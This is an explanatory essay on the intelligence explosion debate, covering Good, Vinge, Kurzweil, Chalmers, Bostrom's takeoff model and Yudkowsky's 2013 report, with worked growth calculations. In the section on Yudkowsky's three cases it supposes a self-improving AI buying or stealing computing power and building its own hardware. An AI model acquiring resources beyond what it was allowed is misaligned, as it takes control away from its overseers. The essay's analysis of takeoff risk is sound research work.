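# Did critics of the intelligence explosion answer the arguments AI safety writers made?

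## What is an intelligence explosion, and what would it mean to answer the case for one?

An intelligence explosion would be a rapid rise in machine intelligence caused by machines taking over the work of improving machines. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea in the mid-twentieth century. Writers on AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI from doing catastrophic harm, later made it one of their main reasons for concern. If a machine went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days, people would have little time to notice and correct a fault. The fullest statements of the case are the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and a 2013 report by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

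Many machine learning researchers and philosophers have published objections to the idea of an intelligence explosion. Whether these objections answer the arguments that safety writers published is a separate question from whether an explosion will happen, and it is harder than it looks because several different arguments share a name.

### Good's argument

Good used the word early. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work on designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then "clearly occur". The version that later writers quote came six years afterwards. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". From that definition he reached the explosion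 in a single further sentence, which breaks down as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any human could.
4. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

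The first three lines form a coherent argument and even give one round of improvement, provided that a single machine can outdo the whole team that built it, which Good took for granted. The fourth line also requires the second machine to design a third, the third a fourth, and so on, without the gains shrinking away. Good gave no rate for these later improvements and didn't estimate how hard each would be. He came closest when he guessed that, if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human intellect, it was "fairly probable" that twice the money would buy ultraintelligence. That guess covers only the step up to the first ultraintelligent machine.

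Good's paragraph doesn't say how fast the process would go, and much of the later dispute is about its speed. The omission is understandable, since the paragraph takes up only a few lines of a long monograph that is mostly about how a brain-like network might store memories and meanings, and Good described the whole work as speculative.

### Three claims called "the singularity"

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge did most to attach the word "singularity", which Good did not use, to machine intelligence, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Vinge told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and he based those dates largely on the steady improvement of computer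 hardware.

Vinge quoted Good's paragraph with approval, but his own claim was broader, because AI was only one of his four routes to superhuman intelligence. The others were computer networks that "wake up", people working in very close union with computers, and biological enhancement of the brain. He thought amplifying human intelligence was probably easier than building AI from nothing. He cared mainly about the break in history that would follow, after which "our models must be discarded". In the same paper he described the "essence" of the event once as superhumanity and once as an intellectual runaway, and a reader could accept the first while doubting the second.

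He also described how he might be wrong. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the computers of 1992 might have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain's computing power. Hardware progress could then level off, because nobody would be able to automate the increasingly complex design work. This scenario takes into account how hard each further improvement becomes, which Good had left out.

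In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) argued from trend lines that technology, like biological evolution before it, progresses exponentially. He called this the "law of accelerating returns." He estimated that the pace of fundamental technical change doubles every decade, while the power of information technology doubles about every year. He argued that the second rate is itself rising because cheaper technology attracts more investment. On these figures, the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. In *A singularity q + a* (2005), Kurzweil put the Singularity at 2045 and forecast that the nonbiological intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. According to The New Republic's *The Prophet*, he has since repeated the forecast in a sequel with even more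 confidence.

Kurzweil also describes a self-improvement loop, in which machines with access to their own designs would revise them in faster and faster cycles. He used the loop to answer people who said that the trend must stop once change becomes too fast for humans to follow. He replied that machines would continue it. Good's inference from better designers to better machines doesn't depend on a trend, so evidence that chips are improving more slowly weakens Kurzweil's date but doesn't affect that inference. A critic could challenge Good's conclusion directly with evidence that each improvement in AI is much harder than the last.

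Some AI safety writing has encouraged critics to treat these claims as one. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues described Good's explosion and then wrote that later authors had called it "the Singularity", citing Kurzweil and Vinge. Popular use of the term is looser still. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) collects views on "the Singularity" from six executives, researchers and philosophers under three questions: whether people can make AI morally good, whether they should merge their brains with it, and whether it will become conscious. None of these questions is about how fast machines would improve machines.

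The philosopher David Thorstad dealt with the confusion by first stating which claim he was criticizing. *Against the singularity hypothesis* follows earlier scholars in dividing any such hypothesis into a quantity, a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a claim that the acceleration will bring a discontinuity in human history. Thorstad's quantity is the general intelligence of artificial agents, which is supposed to grow through recursive self-improvement, where an AI improves AI and the improved AI is better at making the next improvement. This version of the hypothesis descends from Good's claim, and readers can check Thorstad's objections against it.

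### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

"Accelerating" can mean several things, and the differences are large. Suppose three quantities start at 1 and all reach 2 after five years. The first grows linearly, adding the same amount each year. The second grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time of five years. The third grows hyperbolically. Its first doubling takes five years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before.

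| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 8.75 | 2.75 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 9.9 | 2.98 | 3.9 | 100 |
| 10 | 3 | 4 | no finite value |
| 50 | 11 | 1,024 | no finite value |

The doubling times in the last column (5 years, 2.5, 1.25 and so on) add up to ten years, so the formula gives infinitely many doublings before year 10. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense. A real machine would reach some physical limit first, and the formula would stop applying. Exponential growth also becomes enormous, but it stays finite in every year.

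The AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) complained in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that many proponents of a technological singularity argue only for exponential growth, which never produces a mathematical singularity. Kurzweil had already conceded this about his own forecast, writing that growth rates would "still be finite" although they would look vertical to an unenhanced human. Even his "double" exponential growth, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking, yields a finite number at every date. Walsh's complaint is mathematically correct, but it doesn't contradict anything Kurzweil had claimed.

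Walsh's other quibble, which applies more widely, is that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends on the scale used to measure it. On a logarithmic scale, any exponential curve is a straight line. Anyone who says that one machine is "twice as intelligent" as another needs to explain what has doubled, and Good offered no unit of intelligence.

### The proportionality thesis

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt Good's sketch as an explicit argument and called the missing step the proportionality thesis. This is the premise that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its designers, it is also a 10 percent better designer, so its successor is 10 percent more intelligent again. After 25 generations, intelligence has multiplied by about 11,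 and after 50 generations by about 117.

Chalmers also suggested objections that an opponent should press. Intelligence may have an upper limit. Being more intelligent may not make a system much better at design. Or returns may diminish, so that a 10 percent gain leads to a gain of 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. If gains kept halving like this, the total improvement would never exceed about 21 percent. There would be no explosion, even though every machine designed a better one, as Good said it could.

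The thesis specifies the gain per generation but not how long a generation takes. If each generation doubles intelligence and takes five years, the result is the exponential column of the table. If each takes half as long as the one before, because smarter machines also work faster, the result is the hyperbolic column. Chalmers's premise could therefore be true even if the process took decades. The safety writers' worry also depends on speed, which is why Bostrom built a model of it, and why Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, began from Good's paragraph and asked what returns a system would get from using its intelligence to improve itself.

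### Four tests of engagement

Chalmers's article drew 26 commentaries. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers separated those that "engaged my article in detail" from those that took ideas about the singularity in other directions, but he did not spell out what engagement requires. We can apply his distinction by asking four questions.

- Does the critic cite the version under attack? "The singularity", with no author attached, could be Good's loop, Vinge's end of the human era or Kurzweil's curve.
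- Does the critic restate the argument in a form its author would accept? Good wrote that human intelligence would be "left far behind". A critic who has him predicting growth without limit has added a claim, and refuting that claim is refuting a strawman, a weaker or different position put in place of the real one.
- Does the critic attack a premise that the argument needs? Good thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not before the year 2000, and he suggested tiny radio transmitters to connect its artificial neurons. He was wrong about the date, and the radios were optional. His inference from better designers to better machines uses neither.
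- Does the critic meet the replies that the author had already printed? Chalmers raised diminishing returns himself in 2010. Someone who later brings them against him has to take up what he wrote about them.

The earliest exchange of this kind is in Good's monograph. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, since it was easier to make human brains "by the usual method". Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would be uneconomical, but replied that Bowden had overlooked the explosion. In Good's view, the machine worth paying for was one beyond human level, which could design its own successors. Going by Good's summary, Bowden's remark fails the third test, because Good's argument does not depend on a human-level machine being worth its price.

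It would be harsh to criticize Bowden for much else. He was speaking on television, and although the 1959 report existed, the 1965 monograph did not yet. Three rules of fairness follow from cases like his.

Critics have to answer only the authors they choose to criticize. Someone who writes against Kurzweil has to address the trends Kurzweil cites and does not have to discuss Bostrom. But a critic who concludes that the whole idea of an intelligence explosion has failed also has to answer the other authors who argued for it.

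Critics can be faulted for ignoring an argument only if it was in print when they wrote. A critic writing in 2017 could have answered a book from 2014, but one writing in 2011 could not.

An opinion piece or a broadcast need not include the references or the second round of replies expected of a journal article. The second and third tests still apply to it, because a short piece can describe an opponent's claim correctly as easily as a long one can.

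None of the four tests measures whether a critic is right. Suppose someone rejects the intelligence explosion because machines will never be conscious. Good defined his machine by what it can do, so the objection doesn't contradict any of his premises. The gains from self-improvement might still halve with each generation, and then there would be no explosion and the critic's conclusion would be true, though the objection was irrelevant. A critic can also quote Chalmers exactly, attack the proportionality thesis directly, deal with all his replies, and still be wrong about how hard it is to improve a machine.

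## What did Bostrom argue about the speed of self-improvement?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) modelled how long improvement takes, which Chalmers's proportionality thesis leaves open. He dropped the word "singularity" in the first chapter because people had used it in so many senses. He wrote that the case for taking a machine intelligence revolution seriously "need not rely on curve-fitting exercises", which sets him apart from Kurzweil. He doubted that progress would stop once machines matched people, and compared it to a train that will probably "swoosh right by" "Humanville Station".

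Chapter 4 asks how long the next stretch would take, from the first machine with human-level general intelligence to one that is radically superintelligent. Bostrom calls this stretch the takeoff and distinguishes three speeds:

- A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days.
- A moderate takeoff lasts months or years.
- A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries.

In a slow takeoff, governments would have time to pass laws, and researchers could study each system before the next one arrived. In a fast one, people would have to rely on whatever precautions they had already taken.

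### The equation

Bostrom's model has one equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the quality-weighted design effort that goes into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit from its current level. If one more unit takes five years of a researcher's work, ten researchers would add two units a year. Doubling the number of researchers would raise that to four, and so would halving the work needed per unit.

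Bostrom's equation is true by definition, as Grace (2014) noted in *Superintelligence 6*, her guide to the chapter for an online reading group. Showing that AI is hard to improve would not refute it, because that would only mean that recalcitrance is high. Critics can dispute Bostrom's predictions about how optimization power and recalcitrance would change, but those predictions are hard to test directly because he gave no units for either quantity or for intelligence.

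### Why recalcitrance might be low

Bostrom did not think intelligence was easy to raise in general. In Grace's summary, he expected steeply diminishing returns from better public health and diet. He thought genetic enhancement would get easier as methods improved and then harder again, and that the time children take to grow up would limit its pace in any case. He also thought organizations were hard to improve, since people put enormous effort into improving them, yet the world becomes only a couple of percent more productive each year.

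He thought machines might be different, for five reasons.

First, researchers might have almost everything they need for a powerful AI except one key idea. Progress would look slow until they found it, and then a small amount of further work would produce a very large gain.

The second is a shift from specialized methods to general reasoning. Suppose a program has both and always uses whichever works better. Its specialized methods score 50 on some test and gain a point a year, while its general reasoning scores 10 and doubles every year. An observer would see yearly scores of 50, 51, 52, 80 and 160. The jump after the third score needs no extra effort, because it happens when general reasoning, which was easier to improve, overtakes the specialized methods.

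Bostrom also warned that people could misjudge such progress. He followed Yudkowsky in suggesting that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence, as Brundage (2015) recounts in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book. Someone who sees every machine below the human range as stupid could miss large improvements and conclude that recalcitrance is high when it is low.

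Bostrom's third reason was content, meaning software improvements other than changes to core algorithms. His main example was knowledge that people have already written down. A machine that could read quickly and with understanding could absorb the Library of Congress or the whole internet.

The fourth is hardware. A project with a working system could scale it up by orders of magnitude by buying more computers. Over a longer period, chips would also improve, and if demand from AI raised prices, manufacturers would have a reason to build more capacity.

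The fifth reason applies only if the first human-level machine is a whole brain emulation, a detailed computer copy of a particular person's brain. Before the first emulation works, progress depends on expensive scanning equipment and on interpreting the images. Afterwards, engineers can work on the software instead. *Against the singularity hypothesis* gives two of Bostrom's examples. Engineers could simplify the neuron model so that it runs faster, and they could emulate other people to get a wider range of workers.

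Several of these gains would run out, and Grace objected that most developers would probably have used them up before reaching human level. Bostrom himself expected diminishing returns to set in some time after the first emulations, and allowed that restrictive regulation could also raise recalcitrance. He also thought that improving collective intelligence through the internet would probably get harder as people used up the easiest gains. For AI algorithms, he considered recalcitrance hard to judge and argued only that it could be very low.

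### Why optimization power would rise

Bostrom was more confident about the top half of the fraction, the effort put into improving the machine. He expected this effort to grow in two stages, unless people took deliberate steps to prevent it. In the first, a machine near human level attracts interest and money, so more people work on improving it. The second begins at what he called the crossover, after which improvement is "mainly driven by the system's own actions". From then on, every gain in intelligence also adds to the effort behind the next gain. He placed two more milestones after the crossover: one system matching the combined intellect of humanity, and then strong superintelligence.

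Ordinary technology is a long way from crossover, even when its makers use it themselves. Grace imagines that Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster to use. If Google's staff spend 0.5 percent of their working time searching, they save 0.05 percent of it, and their next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback loop is negligible. If Google's products also drove its employees to work, fed them and organized their thoughts, and all of these improved by 10 percent at once, the staff might become nearly 10 percent more productive, which Grace would count as crossover.

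Bostrom thought the rise in optimization power could produce a fast or moderate takeoff on its own, and that falling recalcitrance would make one even more likely. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff looked likely, but wrote that a slow takeoff "cannot be excluded". Brundage quotes that phrase, but *Against the singularity hypothesis* leaves it out when it reports that Bostrom found a fast or moderate takeoff "highly likely".

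Bostrom's conclusion covers a very wide range of outcomes. To contradict it, a critic would have to show that a takeoff would probably take decades. Showing only that machines can't become superintelligent in a few days is not enough, because the conclusion also covers moderate takeoffs, such as one that lasts five years.

### How recalcitrance determines the growth curve

The equation gives a growth curve only once someone specifies how effort and recalcitrance depend on intelligence. Take the period well after crossover, when nearly all the effort comes from the machine, and assume that this effort is proportional to its intelligence, I. Assume also that recalcitrance is proportional to I^a, where the number a describes how the difficulty changes as the machine improves. Dividing one by the other gives

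dI/dt = kI^(1−a)

Here dI/dt is the rate at which intelligence changes and k is a constant. If intelligence starts at 1, the solution is I = (1 + akt)^(1/a) for every value of a except 0, where it is e^(kt). The value of a decides what kind of growth results:

- If a is below 0, each further unit is easier to gain than the last. Growth is hyperbolic.
- If a is 0, every unit costs the same and growth is exponential.
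- If a is between 0 and 1, each unit is harder than the last, but the machine's growing ability partly makes up for it. Growth is faster than linear and slower than exponential.
- If a is 1, difficulty rises exactly as fast as ability and growth is linear. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, later pressed this case against Bostrom.
- If a is above 1, growth is slower than linear.

Bostrom discussed a version of the first case and the second case, constant recalcitrance. Hoffman, in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, worked through both and then extended the model to the rest of the family. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, still uses this family, writing it with a single exponent r, which equals 1 − a, but points out that it omits some kinds of growth. For example, if the growth rate is proportional to I log I, growth is double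 exponential, the kind Kurzweil described, and stays finite at every date.

Whether exponential growth is explosive depends on the growth rate, k. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2 percent a year, but about 20 years with a doubling every two years. Constant recalcitrance alone therefore does not establish a fast or moderate takeoff, and Bostrom recognized that it might produce only modest growth.

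### The 18-month example

In a numerical example on page 76 of the book, Bostrom asked readers to suppose that, before the system can do much to improve itself, people apply roughly constant optimization power to it and its capacity doubles every 18 months. He described this rate as roughly in line with software advances combined with Moore's law, the historical tendency of the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years.

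The calculation goes as follows.

1. Under constant effort, going from 1 unit of capacity to 2 takes 18 months of work, and so does going from 2 to 4. The second step yields twice as many units for the same work, so each unit costs half as much. This is why Bostrom wrote that the supposition "entails recalcitrance declining as the inverse of system power". In the notation above, a is −1.
2. Choose the units so that outside effort equals 1 and the machine's own effort equals I. Crossover then comes at I = 1, and total effort is 1 + I.
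3. Dividing effort by recalcitrance gives dI/dt = kI(1 + I). When I is very small this is close to kI, which doubles every 18 months if k = ln 2/18, or about 0.0385 per month.
4. The solution is I/(1 + I) = ½ × 2^(t/18), where t is the number of months since crossover.

The left side of the last line is the machine's share of the total effort. That share is one half at crossover and doubles every 18 months, so it would reach 100 percent at month 18. Since people still contribute a fixed amount, that can happen only if the machine's intelligence is infinite.

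Under this equation, intelligence doubles after 7.5 months. It reaches 10 times its crossover level after 15.5 months, 100 times after 17.7 months and 1,000 times after 17.97 months. These results match the book's figures as reported in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, which are a doubling in 7.5 months, a thousandfold increase within 17.9 months and infinite intelligence at 18 months. The example is a moderate takeoff by Bostrom's definition, although most of the growth comes in the last few weeks.

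Like any equation for a hyperbolic curve, this one stops applying before the curve reaches infinity. In a famous example from 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) recounts that their curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth slowed decades before that date.

Ord doubts that anyone who works on such models expects a literal infinity. He thinks a hyperbola can still be useful if it fits the data over a large range of capability before some limit takes over. One limit he identifies is the time an AI system takes to build a better one. Growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. In Bostrom's example, the tenth doubling after crossover takes less than a day. If each new system takes weeks to build, progress must fall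 behind the curve before then, unless each system is a much larger improvement on the last.

### What the result depends on

The most important assumption is that recalcitrance keeps falling after crossover as it did before. The table below changes only a and keeps the rest of the example the same, including the speed of progress at crossover.

| Recalcitrance each time intelligence doubles | a | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold | Later growth |
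|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by half | −1 | 7.5 months | 18 months | Infinite at 18 months |
| Falls by 29% | −0.5 | 8.8 months | 3.3 years | Infinite at 3.4 years |
| Stays the same | 0 | 10.5 months | 13 years | Exponential |
| Rises by 41% | 0.5 | 12.7 months | 129 years | Quadratic |
| Doubles | 1 | 15.4 months | About 2,150 years | Linear |

The times for the first doubling differ by only a factor of two, but the times for a thousandfold increase differ by a factor of more than 1,400. Someone who watched a machine double in intelligence after crossover would still know little about how long the rest of the increase would take. Bostrom's five reasons suggest that recalcitrance could be low or could drop suddenly around human level, but the example requires it to keep halving with every doubling for as long as the growth lasts.

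The value of −1 depends on assuming that effort was constant. Hoffman reports that Bostrom acknowledged in a footnote that the resources going into chip development seem to have been increasing. If so, some of the historical progress came from extra effort and not from falling recalcitrance. If effort had doubled every 36 months while capacity doubled every 18, a would be −0.5. If both had doubled every 18 months, a would be 0, and growth after crossover would be exponential.

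*Against the singularity hypothesis* cites research on chips according to which the effort needed to sustain Moore's law rose about eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Effort therefore doubled roughly four times while transistor counts doubled about 21 times, which gives a rough estimate of −0.8 for *a*. Effort was far from constant, but growth after crossover would still be hyperbolic if transistor counts are the measure of capacity.

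The example also treats capacity and intelligence as the same quantity, which Thorstad disputes. If each doubling of capacity instead added a fixed amount of intelligence, steady doublings under constant effort would mean constant recalcitrance, and growth after crossover would be exponential. If each doubling also took more effort than the last, as it did with chips, recalcitrance would rise and growth would be slower than exponential.

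## What did Yudkowsky's 2013 report add?

Bostrom's growth curve depends on whether recalcitrance keeps falling as a machine improves, which his equation cannot determine. Yudkowsky had looked for evidence on this point a year before Bostrom's book came out. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he asked whether a system that uses its intelligence to become more intelligent gains enough to keep improving. He called this the question of returns on cognitive reinvestment. The system could add hardware, get faster hardware or improve its algorithms, and each might bring different returns.

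In *New report*, Yudkowsky described the 2013 text as a compact and, he hoped, more coherent successor to his 2008 blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson had already modelled an economy that speeds up because firms can copy human-level workers as software, but his model had no minds that build smarter minds. Yudkowsky narrowed the question to how fast an AI could improve itself if it tried and nobody interfered. He set aside whether it would want to improve itself and whether governments would stop it.

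Yudkowsky usually defined intelligence as efficient optimization across many domains. By "optimization power" he meant the ability to steer events toward preferred outcomes, as a chess program steers the board toward a win. Bostrom used the phrase for the effort spent on improving a machine. For this question, Yudkowsky thought it wiser to reason from observable things such as brain sizes, chip speeds and chess ratings.

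### Fermi's reactor

Yudkowsky introduced the question with the example of the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started at the University of Chicago on 2 December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces this way. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1.

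Fermi's team raised k by pulling a neutron-absorbing rod out of the pile in six-inch steps. After each step the neutron count rose and then levelled off. Then Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and correctly predicted that the count would keep climbing. With k at 1.0006, the count doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later. Those 14 doublings multiplied the count by about 16,000.

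At that value of k, one doubling takes about 1,155 rounds of fission, so the reaction's speed depends on how long each round lasts. About 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out late, from the breakdown of fission products, and they made the average round much longer. The prompt neutrons, which came out at once, gave a k of only 0.9946 by themselves, too low to sustain a reaction. If they alone had brought k to 1.0006, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second.

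Yudkowsky borrowed the distinction between prompt and delayed effects from nuclear fission, though he wrote that he intended no argument by analogy, since uranium atoms aren't intelligent. An AI could use better code or rented computers almost at once, but it would have to wait years for a new chip factory. Chalmers's proportionality thesis leaves out this delay.

Fermi understood uranium well enough to calculate in advance that his nuclear pile would go critical between its 56th and 57th layers. Yudkowsky conceded that nobody understood cognitive algorithms well enough to make a comparable calculation about self-improvement. He hoped only to find out whether it would die out, continue steadily or keep accelerating.

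### The three cases

He described these outcomes as three values of k:

- With k below 1, there is an "intelligence fizzle". Most problems need exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance, so self-improvement soon stops paying. Engineers might build an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but the easy discoveries would be gone, and millions of copies would achieve only a little more than one.
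- With k slightly above 1, there is an "intelligence combustion". The world economy already grows exponentially by reinvesting what it produces, and AI gradually raises the growth rate. No single system matters much. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who expected the economy to double every month to every year, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed the summary.
- With a prompt k far above 1, there is an "intelligence explosion". One system finds improvements that it can use at once, first in its own software and then by buying or stealing computing power. When those run out, it is clever enough to design molecular machinery and build better hardware itself.

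Yudkowsky defended the idea of an intelligence explosion, but he also set out the argument that self-improvement would fizzle out because of diminishing returns. He wrote that he knew of nobody who had defended a fizzle seriously and at length. Anyone who raised diminishing returns against him after 2013 was repeating an objection he had already published and tried to answer.

### Diminishing returns and chess

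In the fizzle case, an amount of work w put into self-improvement returns log(w). If w is 100, the first return is 4.61, using natural logarithms. Adding that to the original 100 and reinvesting the total returns log(104.61), or 4.65. Adding 4.65 to the original 100 and reinvesting returns 4.65 again, and no later round returns more than 4.651.

This is the corrected formula. Readers commenting on the announcement pointed out that the sum in the first version, log(w) + log(log(w)) and so on, does not converge. With w = 100, its fourth term is negative and its fifth is undefined. Yudkowsky replaced it and explained that a more faithful model would let all the returns accumulate. In that model, the investment grows from 100 to about 680 over 100 rounds, while the return per round rises from 4.6 to 6.5. A constant return of 4.6 would bring the total to about 560, so growth in the accumulating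 model isn't much faster.

Computer chess partly fits this pattern. Elo ratings measure players' strength, and a fixed gap between two players' ratings means fixed odds of winning. An unchanged chess program given exponentially more computing power searches only linearly deeper, and its rating seems to rise linearly too, so chess looks like a fizzle when only the hardware improves.

But chess programs had also improved, recently much faster than the hardware. Yudkowsky compared Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, with a later program called Deep Rybka 3. By his figures, Deep Blue had a rating of about 2,700 and ran on 11.8 billion operations per second, while Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 on 2.4 billion, about a fifth of the computing power.

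These are measurements, but people wrote the better chess programs. The comparison shows that better algorithms produced large gains in one narrow field, but not that a program could have found those algorithms or that the next 500 points would come as easily.

### Causes below the trend lines

Yudkowsky listed a dozen observations, two of them about chess, and the rest are just as mixed. Intel's research spending had grown exponentially, and so had chip performance, which doubled faster. The number of scientific papers was doubling about every 27 years, yet he doubted that the world had changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He concluded that no single law of returns covered all these cases, and that nobody should pick one historical curve and extend it to AI.

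He explained why with the Lucas critique, an idea from economics. Economists had observed a trade-off between inflation and unemployment, called the Phillips curve, while the US Federal Reserve was trying to moderate inflation. When the Federal Reserve gave up that goal to lower unemployment, employers and workers changed their expectations, and the curve shifted. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that to predict a new policy's effect, economists must model the causes of such a curve, because the policy may change the curve itself.

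Yudkowsky considered what would happen to Moore's law if chip engineers ran on the chips themselves. Chips had doubled in speed about every 18 months while the engineers' brains stayed the same. He saw no reason for the doubling time to stay the same if the engineers got faster too. When he once put this to Kurzweil in person, Kurzweil answered, as he had in print, that the machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought the researchers drove the trend, so faster researchers should speed it up.

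Taken literally, Yudkowsky's reasoning gives a hyperbolic curve that reaches infinite speed after 36 months. He did not trust that figure. Like Bostrom's similar example, it ignores the extra effort that went into each generation of chips. He also doubted that Moore's law would matter much in an explosion, because an AI would improve its code rather than wait for a factory. He kept only the qualitative prediction that progress would be faster than the old trend.

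Hanson distrusted this way of arguing and preferred the "outside view", which forecasts a case from the record of similar cases. He thought it was far too easy to invent new mechanisms and abstractions, and that people should test them on familiar problems before applying them to the distant future. Yudkowsky replied that people who took the outside view kept choosing different records. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, Hanson chose earlier economic transitions such as farming and industry, and one online commenter chose failed prophecies of a new world. Yudkowsky admitted that complicated models are hard to fit to little data. The Lucas critique is a good reason to doubt that an old trend will continue unchanged, but it gives no estimate of how much the trend will change.

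### Human evolution

Yudkowsky's main evidence for an explosion was the evolution of the human brain, which is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. If a mutation let the brain do the same work on 19 percent, and extra thinking brought little benefit, natural selection would favor the energy saving and the brain would shrink. Hominid brains grew instead, so he inferred that better neural algorithms had made additional brain tissue more worthwhile, just as cheaper electric light can lead people to spend more on lighting.

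The growth in brain size also counts against one strong version of the fizzle. If intelligence always required exponentially more hardware, evolving from *Australopithecus*, an early hominid, to modern humans might have taken a hundredfold increase in brain size, but the actual increase was far smaller. Yudkowsky conceded that brain sizes tell us little else about how much intelligence extra hardware adds, because most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees probably lies in the algorithms.

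He also noted that evolution took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million more to reach *Homo sapiens*. If improvements had been getting much harder, he argued, the later step should have taken far longer. He acknowledged that these species are only convenient markers in the fossil record and that the dates don't show how much intelligence each step added, but he answered that a graph of brain size over time looks linear or somewhat steeper. He also thought that steeply falling returns would have let other species catch up, leaving humans with close rivals today.

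Natural selection may have favored intelligence more and more strongly, which would hide diminishing returns. Yudkowsky used a standard result from population genetics to limit how much this could have happened. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through a whole population of size N, which takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. With a 3 percent advantage and 100,000 individuals, the chance is 6 percent and the time is 768 generations. With a 0.3 percent advantage, the chance falls to 0.6 percent and the time rises to about 7,700 generations. If the benefit of each improvement had fallen that far, the evolution of the brain would have nearly stopped.

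This is a strong argument about fitness but a weaker one about intelligence. Yudkowsky acknowledged that if hominids competed to mate with whoever seemed cleverest, a tiny gain in intelligence could have brought a large gain in offspring.

The step from hominids to AI is conjecture. An AI could use its growing intelligence to redesign itself, which hominids could not do with their brains. Yudkowsky reasoned that if steady selection pressure had produced steady gains in hominids, an AI that improved itself would either stall early or improve very rapidly, with little in between. In Bostrom's equation, though, steady gains from steady effort mean only that recalcitrance is constant, and the exponential growth that follows could be slow.

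Yudkowsky's argument for an explosion also required self-improvement to be much faster than evolution. He pointed out that a programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of interacting parts in a day, while evolution needs hundreds of generations to spread one mutation. His argument also required that the difficulty of further improvement not rise sharply just above the human level. He had no minds above that level to observe, so he argued that a sudden rise at exactly that point would be an unexplained coincidence. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who took up Hanson's side in 2018 according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, later disputed this reading of human evolution.

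Yudkowsky used the same history to relax Good's starting condition. Evolution produced humans without any foresight, so a machine might not have to surpass people at everything before it could improve itself. His median guess was that an explosion would take much more than an improved compiler, but significantly less than a fast AI version of von Neumann that could work on many problems in parallel. He based this guess mostly on not knowing where the threshold lay in that wide range.

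### Gains that happen only once

Humans have reached the Moon and chimpanzees have not, but humans are also far more numerous and can talk and write. If most of their advantage comes from accumulating knowledge, and a species crosses the threshold for doing so only once, then a better brain would not bring another gain of the same size. The gap between humans and chimpanzees would then be a poor guide to the gap between AI and humans.

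In response to this objection, Yudkowsky suggested that humans might be only 1 percent of the way past the threshold, since AIs could copy whole skills from one another and people cannot. He then considered the counterargument that going from no sharing to a little might matter more than going from a little to a lot. He replied by asking why, in that case, printing seemed to bring larger returns than speech or writing had.

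Yudkowsky thought it very unlikely that a species as young as ours had already passed every large threshold. He named several abilities that people still lack, such as expanding onto new hardware or rewriting their own source code. This is a judgment of plausibility, and his historical evidence doesn't settle the objection because, as he conceded, growth records can hardly confirm or refute a claim about one-time gains.

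### Speed and numbers

An AI might also gain by thinking faster. Many inventions depend on earlier ones, so they have to be made in sequence. Neurons fire at most about 100 times a second, so a brain can take roughly nine million steps in sequence per day. A 2013 computer processor could take about 100 trillion, though each step was very simple. A mind that ran a million times as fast as a human one would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds.

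But research also needs instruments, and physicists would still have to wait for their particle accelerators. Yudkowsky replied that most laboratories shut overnight so researchers can sleep, which suggests thinking is the usual bottleneck. Readers who commented on the announcement disagreed. One said the computers in his lab often ran all night, and another said many labs run experiments around the clock, with researchers taking shifts.

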